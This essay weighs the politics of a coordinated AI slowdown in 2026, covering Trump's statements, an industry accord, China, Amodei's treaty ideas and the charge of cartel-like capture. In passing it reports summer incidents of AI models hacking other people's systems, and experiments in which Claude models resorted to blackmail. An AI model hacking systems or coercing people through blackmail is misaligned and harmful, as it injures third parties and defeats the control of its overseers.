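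President Trump's statements on AI have changed from month to month. On 14 September, two days after the companies called for a slower pace, he described fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He signed the accord on 29 September. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

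He has been more consistent in accepting voluntary measures and mostly rejecting laws. The accord therefore fits the pessimistic prediction better than Amodei's essay does. The accord calls on companies to stop their models from hacking other people's systems, the fault the summer's incidents exposed, but does not limit the race to build stronger models.

Amodei's third step depends on China. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump refused in early October, despite progress at his summit with President Xi Jinping. The Chinese government has shown concern about the danger. Its economic planning agency said in November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. That month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned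 that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language the strongest on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

Neither statement was an offer to slow down. China could also want strict rules for the models its companies release while still trying to catch up with the United States.

Amodei thought that a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible agreement. He expected an agreement to test models before release to be harder, and a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared that limit with Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side able to deter the other. Satellites could be used to count missile launchers but can't show how a company trains a model, so a similar treaty on AI would probably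 need inspectors inside American and Chinese companies. Neither government had agreed to that.

### Whether it should be hard at all

In *An easy coordination problem?*, the AI researcher Grace (2026) asked in April what prevented an agreement. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei had all said that AI posed a huge risk to humanity. They were rich, clever and powerful, and one of them had been on a world champion team at the negotiating game Diplomacy. She thought that if they decided together to pause, they could surely win over the other people they needed and work out how to verify the pause. Those people included the leader of China, but she doubted that he was beyond reason or incentives.

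Events in September partly support her argument. Five months after she wrote, the same four people publicly agreed within a day on a slower pace. Hume's point about small groups helps explain this, since each of the four could see that his refusal would spoil the agreement. It also suggests they could have said the same thing earlier.

Agreeing on a measure and a limit has taken longer. Three months later, the two companies that had published the most data were still arguing about both. Three months is short for a treaty negotiation, since even the Montreal Protocol took about two years, but Grace was asking why people this powerful and this afraid would need so long.

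Part of the answer is that chief executives have less freedom than her description implies. Martin says the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, each fearing that a rival would exploit its restraint. Investors could also punish restraint. Shares in AI companies fell in the days after the September announcements, and Martin cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5 per cent of US GDP in 2027. A slowdown would therefore affect many people who had no part in the decision. Grace's four chief executives also don't include those of Meta or the Chinese developers, and any of these companies could carry on without them.

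These constraints are real, but the four chose some of them. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to prepare public offerings, and Altman postponed his when he thought safety required it. Anyone who believes the warnings should therefore expect much larger sacrifices from the companies than they have made so far. Yudkowsky and Soares take the companies' behaviour as a sign that they don't respect the problem. A kinder reading is that each leader sincerely wants to slow down but would rather race than let the others win. Both readings fit most of what the companies have done, though the second better explains the training delays.

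### Who gains from a slowdown

A more cynical view is that the leading companies want a slowdown because it would protect them. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself. He writes that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies that can easily afford auditors, evaluators and board committees may not mind rules that a new competitor could hardly meet. Competition authorities usually treat an agreement between rivals to hold back their products as a cartel.

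Whether a limit helps the leading companies depends on how it works. A fixed cap on capability restrains the leaders first and lets everyone else catch up. A limit on the rate of improvement that applied to everyone would preserve their lead, because a company that was a year behind could never move faster than the company in front. Expensive licences would also help the leaders. Pachocki's limits resemble a fixed cap, and Amodei's speed limit resembles a limit on the rate of improvement, though a speed limit might exempt companies that are far behind.

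AI shares fell in September, but they should have risen if investors expected a profitable cartel. This is weak evidence against the cartel charge, because investors may have been thinking about the chips that the companies would no longer buy. Even if the charge is true, a policy can benefit the people who propose it and still prevent a disaster. The charge is a good reason to have outsiders write and enforce the rules, but we can't use it to decide whether to slow down.

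### Whether an earlier pause would have helped

Amodei says that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because people could have done little with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone significantly, so using them to study alignment would have been like using bacteria to study human psychology. He says current models offer a great deal of information, and thinks that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

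This is a reasonable argument about alignment research, and the experiments on Claude's behaviour support it, since researchers could only study blackmail in models that were capable of it. But governments and companies could also have used a pause in 2023 to work out how to verify an agreement, what to measure and what to ask of China, none of which required more capable models. They could have done this without a pause too, but mostly didn't. In July 2026 employees of the leading companies said that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI development deliberately.

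Somebody could also use this argument at any time to say that it is too early to stop, because next year's models will probably teach researchers more than this year's. Amodei avoids this problem by arguing that the time to act is now because capabilities have begun to outrun safety work. Whether he is right about the timing depends on how far away the first critical try is, which he can't know.

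### An unfinished case

The events of autumn 2026 show that some pessimists go too far when they say that nobody will ever slow down alone, or that the failures of weak AI systems will never make people worry about strong ones. These events can't show that such responses are common or that they will last. So much happened within a few weeks that nobody can say how much the attack on Hugging Face contributed by itself.

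If AI never causes a catastrophe, people may still disagree about whether restraint prevented one or alignment was easier than they feared, much as they still disagree about why there has been no nuclear war.

More modest evidence should come sooner. Amodei said Anthropic's next training run would start in January 2027 at the earliest. If the company waits longer because its safety work is unfinished, even while OpenAI and Google press ahead, it will have given up more by holding back than any company had by early December. If it starts on time because a rival is about to overtake it, that would support Martin's view that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma.
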